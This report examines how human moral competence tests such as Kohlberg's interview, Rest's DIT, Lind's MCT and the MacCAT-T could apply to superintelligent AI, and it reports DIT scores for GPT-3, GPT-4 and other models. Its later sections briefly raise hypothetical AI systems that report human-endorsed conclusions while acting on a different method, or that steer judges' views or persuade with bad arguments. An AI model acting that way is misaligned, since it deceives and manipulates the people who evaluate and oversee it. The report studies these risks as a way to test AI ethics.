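# Testing the Moral Reasoning of Superintelligent AI: How Far Human Competence Tests Can Be Adapted

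## How do tests of human moral competence work?

Psychologists and clinicians use tests of moral competence to assess how a person reasons about right and wrong, or whether a person can make a serious decision for themselves. Several of the best known descend from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began interviewing young people about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. People wrote these tests, calibrated them on other people, and score them by reading answers they can understand. An AI system might one day reason about ethics so well that no human could fully follow it, and it is unclear what a human examiner's score would mean then. Nobody has shown that such a system exists, but researchers already give the human tests to existing AI systems. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023)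 gave the Defining Issues Test to seven of them. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) used dilemmas from three of the human tests to seed a new dataset.

A *language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and responds to prompts with text and often actions. A *superintelligent system* is an AI system that reasons better than the best humans in nearly every field, including, in this report, ethics. The *test-taker* is the person or AI system being tested, and the *judge* is the person or AI system that assesses the answers. A *construct* is the unobserved trait that the makers of a test want to measure. Moral competence is a construct because we can observe only ratings, choices and explanations. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as intended. A *scoring key* is the rule, set before anyone takes the test,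 for which answers earn which marks.

*Moral performance* means giving morally appropriate answers, while *moral competence* means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Performance can easily occur without competence. *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) discusses a large American study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave participants the chance to cheat and recorded whether they did. A participant who did not cheat counted as honest. Lind points out that such a participant may have had high moral standards, or may simply have known all the answers and had no need to cheat, and the record of conduct would be the same either way.

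### Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview

Kohlberg tried to identify the difference by asking people for their reasons. His Moral Judgment Interview presents the participant with a dilemma. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz has a dying wife, an inventor in town has a drug that could save her, and Heinz has failed to get it by other means. The participant is asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg cared more about the kind of reason people gave than about their answer, and he sorted reasons into six stages on three levels. The stages below follow the outline by Tanmay and colleagues; the remarks about Heinz are illustrations and do not come from Kohlberg's manual.

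| Level | Stage | What the reasoning turns on | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Punishment and fear of consequences | He should not steal, because the police will catch him. |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | One's own needs, and the exchange of favours | He should steal, because she would do the same for him. |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval and good relationships | He should steal, because a good husband looks after his wife. |
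| Conventional | 4 | Law, authority and social order | He should not steal, because society cannot run if people pick which laws to obey. |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Fair principles and individual rights, even against the law | He should steal, because her right to live outweighs a right of property. |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Universal ethical principles | He should steal, because anyone in anyone's position ought to put a life before property. |

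Most of these arguments have a counterpart at the same stage that supports the opposite decision. A stage 4 reasoner might defend the theft by appealing to a husband's duties, and a stage 1 reasoner might defend it out of fear of what the wife's family would do. The stage therefore depends on the reason given, whichever decision it supports.

Lind, a critic who built a rival test, describes how the interview works. The interviewer presents several dilemmas constructed so that either decision violates some moral principle. The participant says whether the protagonist acted rightly, and why. The interviewer asks follow-up questions to get a fuller picture of the reasons, then asks what could justify the opposite opinion. Afterwards, a trained scorer works through the transcript. In the early version, the scorer read everything the participant had said and decided which stage fitted best.

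The later version is scored more like an exam. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published a two-volume manual in 1987, under which the scorer breaks the transcript into separate items and assigns each one to the stage it represents. The scorer also considers context. For example, the remark that Heinz would go to prison is stage 1 on its own. But if the participant adds that Heinz should accept prison, because someone who breaks a law on principle owes the law that much, the scorer treats the remark as part of that higher-stage idea. The person's overall result then depends partly on numerical information, which determines their major and minor stages (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997, *Alchemy and Beyond*).

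Kohlberg postulated that a person's moral thinking forms a structured whole and that people pass through the stages in a fixed order. By Lind's account, he considered a scoring method valid only if its results agreed with both postulates, and he and his students revised the scoring several times because the early interviews did not agree well enough. The revisions also dropped the hard counterarguments and, eventually, stage 6. Adjusting a test that gives strange results is normal, but if its makers adjust it until the results match their theory, the match is no longer much evidence for the theory. Much of the later dispute over the interview concerns this problem.

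### Rest's Defining Issues Test

Interviews take a lot of time and require a trained scorer. James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wanted a test that a whole class could fill in at once. He published the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 1974. Kohlberg was amused and compared the project to alchemy, with multiple-choice answers as the base metal and a moral development score as the gold.

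Rest came to think that the interview was the weaker method. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) argues this from the differences between interview studies. Kohlberg's interviewees talked like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kohlberg admired. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists, and a third team's said that they did not deliberate about their moral actions at all. Rest and colleagues conclude that people have no more direct access to how they reach moral judgments than to how they digest food. Similarly, a three-year-old can speak grammatically without being able to state a rule of grammar. Interviewees get no credit for such tacit knowledge, which is one explanation for why Kohlberg found so little post-conventional thinking.

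People taking the DIT therefore have to recognise good considerations, whereas in the interview they had to produce their own. The original version has six dilemmas, including Heinz, and the 1999 revision has five. Each dilemma is followed by twelve short questions that somebody might think relevant to the decision. The test-taker first says what the protagonist should do ("can't decide" is allowed), then rates each question for importance, and finally ranks the four most important.

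The real items are for sale and not public, but *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes part of an imitation. Timmy, a software engineer, discovers a bug that endangers the privacy of many customers, and only he can fix it. But he has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding. Should he go to the wedding or fix the bug? One of the twelve considerations is whether his employer will fire him if he leaves the bug alone. Another is whether he should follow his conscience and his loyalty to a friend. The statements are deliberately sketchy because Rest thought a reader would find a fragment of an argument important only if they already had the way of thinking needed to complete it.

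The scoring key assigns the statements to Kohlberg's stages in advance. The best-known score, the P-score, uses only the test-taker's ranking of the statements, not their decision about whether Timmy should go to the wedding. A *principled* statement (stage 5 or 6) earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. If a test-taker's top four are statements 12, 7, 3 and 9, in that order, and only 12 and 3 are principled, the score is 4 + 2 = 6 points out of a possible 10, or 60%. With six dilemmas, the total is out of 60, and the scorer converts it to a percentage in the same way. The maximum score is 95, not 100, because some dilemmas do not offer four principled statements.

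A test like this invites bluffing. Someone who wants to look wise can pick whatever sounds most philosophical, so Rest scattered a handful of statements through the test that have a lofty sound and complicated syntax and mean nothing. A reader who grasps the arguments passes over them. A reader who chooses by style does not, and gives themselves away. Ranks on these items carry the same weights of 4 to 1, and under the original rule a total of 8 or more voided the whole answer sheet, which is what a test-taker would get by putting nonsense first in two dilemmas. The 1999 revision lets that person through and voids the sheet only above 10. Other checks look for ratings that contradict the rankings, for missing answers, and for people who give every item the same mark. (Some participants had filled in the answer bubbles to draw Christmas trees.)

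The old checks for careless answers probably also removed some people whose moral reasoning was simply less developed. When Rest and colleagues gave both versions of the test to 200 people, the old checks excluded 46 of them and the new checks excluded 8. The old checks excluded 58% of the ninth-graders but only 8% of the graduate and professional students. The new, looser checks produced stronger correlations, probably because they kept the low scorers in.

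Rest and colleagues list seven criteria for deciding whether the score measures moral judgment, most of which predict who should score higher. Education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores in mixed samples. In the 1999 sample, average scores on the newer index rose from 20.5 among ninth-graders to 30.6 among new college students, 40.4 among final-year students and 53.3 in the graduate and professional group. That last group was mostly dentistry students and included three moral philosophers, fewer than the researchers had hoped for. Scores also rise after courses of dilemma discussion, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups, and they correlate at about 0.6 with separate tests of how well people comprehend moral arguments.

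This is a respectable body of evidence for a psychological test, but it rests on the assumption that more education tends to bring better moral judgment, so scores that rise with education count in the test's favor. The top of the scale was set in a similar way. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, Rest noticed early on that professionals in political science and philosophy got the highest P-scores, and he used them to anchor the upper end.

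Rest's group developed the newer index, N2, in the same way. Because the P-score ignores how test-takers respond to low-stage items, the group tried dozens of alternatives, checking whether each produced the expected trends in a fixed set of earlier studies better than the P-score did. Nearly all did worse. N2, which did better, adds a second component: the difference between a person's average ratings of stage 5 and 6 items and of stage 2 and 3 items, divided by the spread of that person's ratings. It therefore rewards people for rejecting low-stage reasons as well as for favouring high-stage ones. Rest and colleagues credit Georg Lind with recognising the importance of that difference in the 1970s.

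### Lind's Moral Competence Test

Lind, the German psychologist whose complaints about Kohlberg's scoring appear above, had gone further and concluded that the DIT shared the fault, because it marks people against an outside standard and sets them no morally difficult task. His Moral Competence Test, first published in the 1970s as the Moral Judgment Test, does include such a task. People have to give the other side credit for a good point, a difficulty most will recognise from heated arguments.

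The test-taker reads two dilemmas and judges whether the protagonist in each made the right decision. For each dilemma, the test-taker then rates six arguments for the decision and six against it on a scale from −4 (reject) to +4 (accept), giving 24 ratings in all. Each of the six arguments on a side represents a different one of Kohlberg's six types of reasoning, and experts on his theory reviewed the wording. As in a factorial experiment, the test includes every combination of dilemma, side and type of reasoning. Researchers can therefore calculate how much of the variation in one person's ratings is associated with the quality of the arguments and how much with whether they support or oppose the decision.

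The C-score is the share that goes with quality, from 0 to 100. Four ratings are enough to show the calculation. Take one strong and one weak argument on each side of the test-taker's own opinion:

| Argument | Fair-minded rater | Partisan rater |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, for own opinion | +4 | +4 |
| Strong, against own opinion | +2 | −2 |
| Weak, for own opinion | 0 | +2 |
| Weak, against own opinion | −2 | −4 |

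The fair-minded rater's four ratings average 1. They differ from that average by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the squares of these differences add up to 20, which is the total variation. To find how much of it is due to quality, we replace each rating with the average for arguments of the same quality, which is 3 for the two strong arguments and −1 for the two weak ones. Each of these values is 2 away from the overall average, so the squared differences add up to 16. Quality therefore accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variation, and agreement with the rater's own opinion accounts for the remaining 20%.

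The partisan's ratings average 0, and their total variation is 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Strong arguments average 1 and weak ones −1, so argument strength accounts for 4 of the 40, or 10%, and side-taking accounts for the other 90%. The partisan prefers strong arguments to weak ones on each side, but an argument's strength affects its rating much less than its side does. Real test-takers look more like the partisan. Lind reports that group average scores rarely exceed 30.

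The formula measures how closely ratings follow the type of argument, but not whether the stronger types get the higher ratings. Somebody who gave the weak arguments +4 and +2 and the strong ones 0 and −2 would also score 80%. This suits Lind's definition of moral competence, which is narrower than the one above: the ability to resolve problems and conflicts through thinking and discussion on the basis of one's *own* moral principles, without resorting to violence, deceit or submission to others. In practice, he says, hardly anyone ranks the types upside down. The six types can be ordered in 720 ways, but people in study after study prefer them in the order Kohlberg predicted. The test also reports attitudes to each type separately, which would show a consistent preference for bad arguments that the C-score alone would miss.

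Researchers disagree about whether the C-score measures competence. Lind says that every study so far has confirmed the test's validity. Biggs and Colesante (2015), whose abstract the reference entry *Moral Competence Test (MCT)* reproduces, tested 772 people in two American samples. They found that Lind's own criteria held up reasonably well, but when they controlled for which stages people preferred, higher C-scores were associated with less democratic attitudes and more dogmatism. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures open-minded moral discussion. One guess is that people who apply one scheme rigidly to every argument produce the regular pattern that the formula rewards.

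Lind also wants the test used only for research and for evaluating teaching methods, and he rules out using it for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Users of such tests do not always respect this limit. He argues that tests become less useful when much depends on them, so people have to keep replacing the content.

### The MacArthur tool for treatment decisions

Doctors sometimes have to make a high-stakes judgment about whether a patient is able to consent to treatment or refuse it. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is designed to help them make that judgment. It assesses how a patient decides without using an answer key for what they should decide, which makes it relevant here even though it doesn't test morality.

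The MacCAT-T is a semi-structured interview. The clinician explains the patient's condition and the recommended treatment, including its risks, benefits and alternatives, and asks questions along the way. *The MacCAT-T* (1997), the paper in which Thomas Grisso and colleagues introduced the interview, lists four abilities. *Understanding* is grasping the relevant information about the illness and the treatment. *Appreciation* is recognizing that this information applies to one's own situation and what the consequences would be for oneself. *Reasoning* is thinking through the possible risks and benefits of the options. The fourth ability is *expressing a choice*. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* describes a related instrument that uses the same four abilities for people who volunteer for medical research.

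A patient who refuses an antipsychotic drug shows understanding if she can repeat what the drug does and how often it causes side effects. If she insists that this information applies to people with schizophrenia but that she is well, the clinician will doubt her appreciation. If she accepts the diagnosis but would rather risk a relapse because the last drug left her unable to work, she may do well on every measure and still refuse. Another patient could accept the drug after equally good reasoning and receive the same ratings.

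In the first trial, Grisso and colleagues compared 40 patients recently hospitalised with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder with 40 matched people from the community who had no mental illness. Different raters gave very similar scores. As a group, the patients did worse on understanding and reasoning, and poor performance was associated with symptoms such as disorganised thinking and hallucinations. Yet many patients did as well as the comparison group, which is a good reason to test these abilities directly rather than infer incapacity from a diagnosis. The trial could not show whether the patients who scored well made good decisions, because the tool does not measure the quality of decisions.

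### Objections to the tests as tests of people

Most criticism has targeted Kohlberg's theory, and therefore the three tests that use his stages. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that the theory treated a male pattern of moral thought as the human standard. In her view, many women reason in terms of care and responsibility within relationships, which Kohlberg's scheme places around stage 3, below appeals to rights and justice. In defense of the DIT, Rest and colleagues reported no significant difference between men and women on any DIT score in their sample of 200, and the Center for the Study of Ethical Development holds that the test is equally valid for both. This answers the charge that women score lower on the DIT, but it does not fully answer Gilligan's deeper objection to how the scale ranks moral reasoning, because men and women could score equally on a test that undervalues care in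 both. Rest and colleagues partly concede this when they say that Kohlberg's approach suits questions about laws and institutions better than questions about personal relationships, where loyalty and partiality are virtues.

The cultural objection is similar. As Tanmay and colleagues summarise it, the tests are biased towards the individualistic cultures of the Global North. Defenders mainly reply that the tests also work in other cultures. Researchers have used the DIT in over 40 countries, and Lind reports that people's order of preference for the six types hardly varies from study to study. Shared preferences are better evidence than wide use, but they show only that people agree on how to rank arguments that Western psychologists wrote.

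Scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) correlate with political attitudes at around 0.4 to 0.6, and Nicholas Emler and colleagues claimed in 1983 that the test actually measures liberalism. Rest and colleagues respond that DIT scores still predict views on civil liberties after controlling for religious fundamentalism and political identity. On the revised test, the correlation after these controls is 0.51. So the scores reflect more than political identity, but they predict support for civil liberties in disputes over issues such as abortion and free speech, and a conservative might fairly ask why that support should count as evidence of sound moral judgment.

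A person can reason well about moral questions and still behave badly. Lind mentions a psychiatrist who found in 1912, to his surprise, that young delinquents upheld the same moral values as everyone else. For the DIT, Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour were significantly related to scores (the figure on the Center's page is 37). A statistically significant link is unlikely to be due to chance but may still be weak, and on the lower count about a third of the measures showed no significant link. Lind makes larger claims for his own test, connecting it with helping people in distress, keeping contracts and whistleblowing. He thinks that inner principles begin to show in behaviour only above a C-score of about 20.

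The psychologist Jonathan Haidt offers a reason why the link might be weak. In Khandelwal and colleagues' account of his view, people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and find reasons afterwards, to justify themselves or influence others. Rest already accepted much of this when he questioned interviews. Instead of asking people to explain their decisions, he had them pick out and rank important considerations, which requires no insight into one's own mind. This is sensible, but the ranking can also be an afterthought, because test-takers have just announced a decision.

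### What each test needs from its judges

The tests differ in how much a judge has to know, and people adapting them for AI systems will care about this more than about the disputes over Kohlberg. Hartshorne and May had to know which act was honest before they could record whether a participant had done it. None of the four later instruments requires the judge to know the correct verdict. A participant can reach the top of the scale whether they say Heinz should steal the drug or not. The closest to an exception is an experimental index on the DIT that counts how often a test-taker's decisions match those of the high-scoring political scientists and philosophers, but it is not part of the P-score.

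Kohlberg's interview and the DIT both need a ranking of reasons, and somebody has to defend that ranking. Kohlberg openly accepted that he owed a philosophical argument for why a higher stage is a better one. The two tests classify reasoning at different times. Kohlberg's scorer has to recognise what stage of reasoning each answer expresses, however oddly the participant puts it. The DIT's statements are classified when they are written, so a computer can score the responses, but test-takers cannot put forward a consideration that the test's designers had not thought of.

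The C-score only requires arguments to be sorted into types, because its formula measures how closely a test-taker's ratings follow that sorting. Treating a high score as good also requires assuming that the types differ in moral quality and that the test-taker prefers the better ones.

The MacCAT-T relies least on the clinician's moral opinions. The clinician can score it without deciding whether the patient ought to take the drug, but must have the medical facts right, because the patient's understanding and, in part, appreciation are scored against them. The clinician must also be able to follow the patient's reasoning to rate it.

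## What would it mean for ethical reasoning to exceed human comprehension?

Human judges can fail to follow an argument for different reasons, and they can still assess much more of it in some cases than in others. The four cases below are this report's own classification, and the superior moral reasoning in the examples is hypothetical.

### Four ways to lose a human judge

The simplest case is an argument that is too long for anyone to hold in mind. Suppose an AI system proposes a new rule for allocating donor kidneys and supports it with 10,000 steps. Some steps are facts about how long patients survive after a transplant. Others are small moral judgments, for example that a year of life counts equally whoever lives it. A doctor or a philosopher could still check any single step.

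Judges could therefore check a random sample of the steps. If they check 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the steps are faulty. But in an argument with 10,000 steps, that could still leave nearly 100 faulty ones, and one may be enough to invalidate the conclusion. Sampling also doesn't reveal what the system left out.

In other cases, people could not have found the argument but can see that it is good once someone explains it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes something similar in the board game Go. After AlphaGo beat top human players, professionals began to study and adopt moves it had discovered. The same might happen in population ethics, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) discusses in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Totalists think a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Critical-level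 theorists think an extra happy life improves a population only if that life is happy enough. An AI system might show that both camps rely on an assumption neither had noticed, and both might agree as soon as they saw it.

Experts could grade an argument like that after hearing it, but a scoring key written in advance would miss it, just as the DIT misses any consideration its designers had not thought of. Expert judgment carries its own risk. Go players could confirm that the new moves were good because the moves won games. Philosophers have no such check on a moral argument they find illuminating, and a skilled persuader can make a bad argument feel illuminating too.

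The problem is worse if people hear the explanation and still can't tell whether the argument is good. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, imagines a superintelligent system that has to decide whether an interaction with a million bots, through a very complex data structure, counts as manipulation. Not wanting to be manipulated is an ordinary human value, but the situation is too complicated for the system to explain to a human, so nobody can say whether it has applied the idea well.

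When judges can't follow an ethical argument, they can't assess it directly. They can still test the system on simpler examples of manipulation, compare its verdicts on related cases, and look for evidence of what produced those verdicts. These checks could give judges good reason to distrust the verdict on the difficult case, for example if it flipped when they changed an irrelevant name, but they would not show that the verdict was right.

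The last possibility is that the argument rests on concepts humans lack or values they reject. A reviewer of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books suggests that we may be as unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics as a dog is to understand calculus. Ethics could have such concepts too. A colour-blind person can't see the difference between a red card and a green one, but can shuffle the cards out of sight and find out whether somebody else reliably tells them apart. Judges could establish in the same way that a system draws some distinction consistently, but not that the distinction matters morally.

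Values that people reject are easier to examine. Suppose a system concludes that we should fill the galaxy with an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, because this would maximize total welfare. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Anyone can understand it, and judges can check whether it follows from the system's premises. Most people would still be horrified, and whether their horror is a reason to doubt the system or their own moral judgment depends on what moral claims are.

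### What "better" means if there are moral facts

Moral realists think some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. The history of moral error is good evidence for this. Bentham's Bulldog quotes a challenge from the philosopher Evan Williams to name one past society that did not systematically discriminate, start unnecessary wars and routinely torture people. Many people in those societies approved of what they were doing, but we don't think their approval made it right. It would be suspicious if ours were the first society to avoid such mistakes.

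If moral realism is true, a system that reasons better than us could be right where every human is wrong, even if we never came to agree with it. A moral test would then have correct answers, but no judge would have a reliable list of them, and a system would not fail merely by disagreeing with the best human experts. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once we have some assurance that AI systems are good at philosophy, we could ask them whether their conclusions are objectively right. That leaves the problem of how to get that assurance without an independent check.

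The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against realism on the grounds that objective moral properties would be unlike anything else in the natural world and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. Some realists reply that moral facts are natural facts, for example about what makes people's lives go well. If they are right, judges could check part of a system's ethics against measurements of health or happiness, although people would still have to agree that these were the right things to measure. Lu also reports Klincewicz and Frank's warning that, without a reliable way to find out moral facts, a system designed to detect them may mistake a bias for a moral fact.

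### What "better" means if moral truth depends on us

Constructivists also believe that moral claims can be true, but not independently of us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that normative truths consist in what agents would agree to under certain conditions. Rawls's theory of justice is a famous model. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains, free and equal citizens agree on terms of cooperation without knowing who they are or what they care about most, and the principles they would choose determine what is just.

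This makes moral knowledge less mysterious, because we work it out from a standpoint we already occupy. It also explains why moral truths should matter to us and how people can be mistaken about them. A slave-owner who would never have agreed to slavery if he hadn't known whether he would be owner or slave is wrong by a standard he can understand.

For a constructivist, reasoning can be superior ethics for us only if we would endorse it after enough reflection. That might include a great deal that we can't follow now. The argument about kidneys qualifies if people would accept it given enough time to read it. Even an argument that no living person can recognise as good might qualify, if better-informed and more patient versions of ourselves would accept it. It is hard to say how much we could improve these imaginary people before their endorsement stopped being relevant to us.

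Constructivists also disagree about whose standpoint counts. Kantians look for principles that every rational agent must accept. Any such principles would bind a superintelligent system as much as they bind us. Humeans such as Sharon Street start from what particular agents happen to value. Street holds that a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view, a formulation that Schwartz and Velasco (2019) take as their starting point. A system with different values could then reason without error to conclusions that were true for it but false for us. Critics object that this view amounts to relativism.

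A constructivist could test a system by giving a panel of judges more time to reflect, better information and the strongest objections, then seeing whether they move towards the system's view. The movement would be good evidence only if the system had not steered it. Carlsmith worries about an AI that can tell that people will give opposite answers depending on how it presents a question. There may then be no clear fact about what people would endorse until somebody decides how to explain the question to them.

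In *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, Matt Prewitt (2024) describes how this could happen to a whole society. As people defer more to AI systems on moral questions, human opinion moves closer to the systems' answers. The systems' scores for agreement with humans then rise even if the systems have not improved.

### What "better" means if moral claims are not true or false

Non-cognitivists think that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing an attitude or giving a kind of instruction, and that the remark is neither true nor false. This view explains, without any mysterious moral facts, why the remark seems to motivate people when "water boils at 100 °C" does not. It also leaves room for moral reasoning, because attitudes can conflict with each other, and Lu points to work by Simon Blackburn and others on how a logic of attitudes might work. Error theorists, by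 contrast, think moral claims are attempts to state facts but are systematically false.

On either view, a system's ethics might be superior because the system is better informed, more coherent or less easily swayed by the wording of a question, but not because it knows more moral truths. Error theorists can also assess a morality by its social effects, such as whether it helps people cooperate. Judges could measure many of these things, so tests would be easier to build than under realism. But a well-informed and perfectly coherent misanthrope might score very well on them.

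Some people might prefer a messy morality that avoids the repugnant conclusion to a more coherent one that accepts it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if rationality requires coherence, these people should welcome the more coherent view, and if it doesn't, AI systems that are good at philosophy won't care much about coherence either. The second claim is less persuasive, because training might lead a system to value coherence even if rationality doesn't require it.

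Prewitt doubts that tests can help on any of these views, because whoever designs a test of moral quality has to take a stance on what moral quality is, which is the question in dispute. Chess players can trust chess engines because everyone agrees on what winning is, but ethics has no equivalent. This is a strong objection to ranking a system above humans, but a weaker one to tests that look for faults, since getting the facts wrong is a fault whichever account of morality is true.

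### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Carlsmith, who works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models but writes here in a personal capacity, focuses mainly on how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar situations. People learn what "honest" means from a limited range of cases. To extend such a concept, philosophers typically adjust their principles and their intuitions about cases until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. AI systems will have to extend human concepts to unprecedented situations, sometimes when no available human could understand the question.

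There may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practice to questions it doesn't settle. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing practice might not determine the answer, and people could still care about extending it in a particular way because that way is theirs, even if they can't describe it. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense.

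He separates the capability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually, because a superintelligent system would know better than we do how humans would extend their concepts. He worries more that the system will do some other kind of philosophy instead. A written exam is poorly suited to detecting this, because a system might correctly report what humans would conclude and then follow a different method in its own decisions.

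Small differences between an AI's moral concepts and human ones would be especially hard to find. Carlsmith imagines an AI with a concept close to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and thinks it might still behave honestly in every case that matters. To tell the two concepts apart, judges would have to look at strange cases, which are the hardest for them to assess. He adds that people can identify much of the worst behaviour without subtle philosophy. They already know that they don't want AI systems to kill everyone or lie about their motives.

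A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* doubts that the capability will arrive in time. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, so AI systems might overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted. The commenter also points out that human traditions disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend their values differently, and compares this to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with. The comparison is fair, but a judge can't use it to decide whose way of extending a concept should get the marks.

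### Does greater capability bring different morals?

For Lu, an AI system would have its own ethics if it could work out its own moral principles, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu thinks current language models cannot work out their own principles and so don't reason morally. *Artificial Persons* (2026) is more generous, crediting current systems with the ability to identify what matters morally in new cases and with greater consistency across different framings than typical human subjects. Even this does not show that they have ethical views of their own.

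A superintelligent system would outperform every human at moral tasks. Lu infers that its ethics would differ from ours "by definition" and calls the eventual divergence inevitable. Lu also says incomprehensible ethics would be a significant sign that superintelligence had emerged.

Being more capable than humans would not by itself make a system morally different from them. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but it gets the same answers we get when we are careful. Similarly, many of the advantages Lu lists, such as resisting framing effects, sticking to moral intentions and giving up a principle when the evidence goes against it, are ones whose opposites humans already regard as faults. A system without those faults might come closer to what we aspire to.

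Lu has better reasons for expecting some divergence. Human morality developed through evolution and social life, and an AI system's morality would have a different origin. The system might also discover new moral concepts, perhaps by modelling minds very unlike ours. The first reason is weaker for language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The second is plausible, but new concepts can add to a morality without overturning it. Lu allows that humans and AI systems might converge, at least until the systems far surpass us, because both can test their judgments against reasons and counterexamples.

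How much we should expect a superior system's moral judgments to diverge from ours depends on which metaethical theory is true. If realism is true and better reasoning leads towards the moral facts, the system should disagree with us mainly where we are mistaken. If Humean constructivism is true, different starting values could produce disagreements that reasoning would never remove. Lu tries to keep the framework neutral between such theories, but a claim that divergence is inevitable depends on one of them being true.

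Incomprehensibility is also poor evidence of superior ethics, because confused systems produce it too. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 10 have superior ethics, and half of those give a baffling answer to some question. A tenth of the other 990 also do. Judges would then see 104 baffling answers, of which only 5 (about 5%) come from superior systems. Judges who treated bafflement as a sign of superior ethics would be making the kind of mistake that the DIT's nonsense items are meant to detect.

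### Must people be able to understand the ethics that governs them?

One might object that reasoning wholly opaque to people could not be good ethics for them. Morality is partly a practice of justifying ourselves to each other. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can hardly consider whether to reject a principle that no one can explain to them. Scanlon's argument concerns what we owe people, but Lu also cites research suggesting that people want sincere, interpretable reasons from whoever makes moral decisions, and trust decision-makers less without them.

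Bentham's Bulldog replies that, on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. We don't think that people who know nothing about cancer need a vote on which treatments to develop. Parents are likewise right to have their baby vaccinated, even though the baby cannot understand their reasons.

These examples show that a decision can be good for someone who doesn't understand it. But in both, other people do understand it and can object on that person's behalf. Doctors can also check whether the treatment works. If no human could understand an argument, nobody could object on others' behalf except perhaps another AI system, which people would need some reason to trust.

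The objection is therefore much stronger against complete opacity than against partial opacity. A patient who drops down the kidney list could not read all 10,000 steps, but she could still learn from the system which considerations counted against her, how much weight each one had and which facts would have changed the result. She or her doctor could then dispute any of these. If the only defence of the rule used a concept that no human has, they could not dispute it.

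## What do the human tests show when an AI system takes them?

In 2023, Tanmay and colleagues reported that GPT-4 scored about as high as a graduate student on the Defining Issues Test (DIT). All seven models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but they still show how hard such a result is to interpret.

The researchers used five of Rest's six original dilemmas and wrote four new ones. They left out the sixth, which asks whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most of the models would not answer it. They gave each model 48 versions of each dilemma, with the statements and possible decisions in different orders. The human figures below are averages that Tanmay and colleagues cite from earlier surveys.

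| Test-taker | P-score |
|---|---|
| Junior high-school pupils | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 29.84 |
| Senior high-school pupils | about 30 |
| Anyone ranking the statements at random | 30.56 |
| College students and average adults | 40 to 46 |
| Graduate students | 53 to 63 |
| GPT-4 | 55.68 |

The other five models came out roughly level with college students and average adults.

GPT-3's score is similar to an older high-school pupil's, but random ranking would earn the same score. GPT-3 often picked the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever their content. The pupils are probably not guessing, because younger pupils score well below chance, which requires a consistent preference for lower-stage reasons. So a score of 30 is not enough to tell whether the test-taker weighed the reasons.

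GPT-4's scores on individual dilemmas also vary widely around its average. In the breakdown by Khandelwal and colleagues, it scored 87 on whether a headteacher should stop a controversial student newspaper, but only 31 on whether to report an escaped prisoner who has led a good life since, with chance at 25 for both.

Khandelwal and colleagues gave the same nine dilemmas to three models in six languages. They used machine translation for five of the languages, and native speakers checked the translations.

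| P-score in | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | not tested |

Poor comprehension may explain why ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi, as it would for a student who took the DIT in a language she half understood. But it does not fully explain why GPT-4's score on the Heinz dilemma fell from 64 in English to 34 in Chinese. GPT-4 could evidently read Chinese, since its score on the student newspaper dilemma stayed at about 80. People's moral judgments also shift with language. They are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

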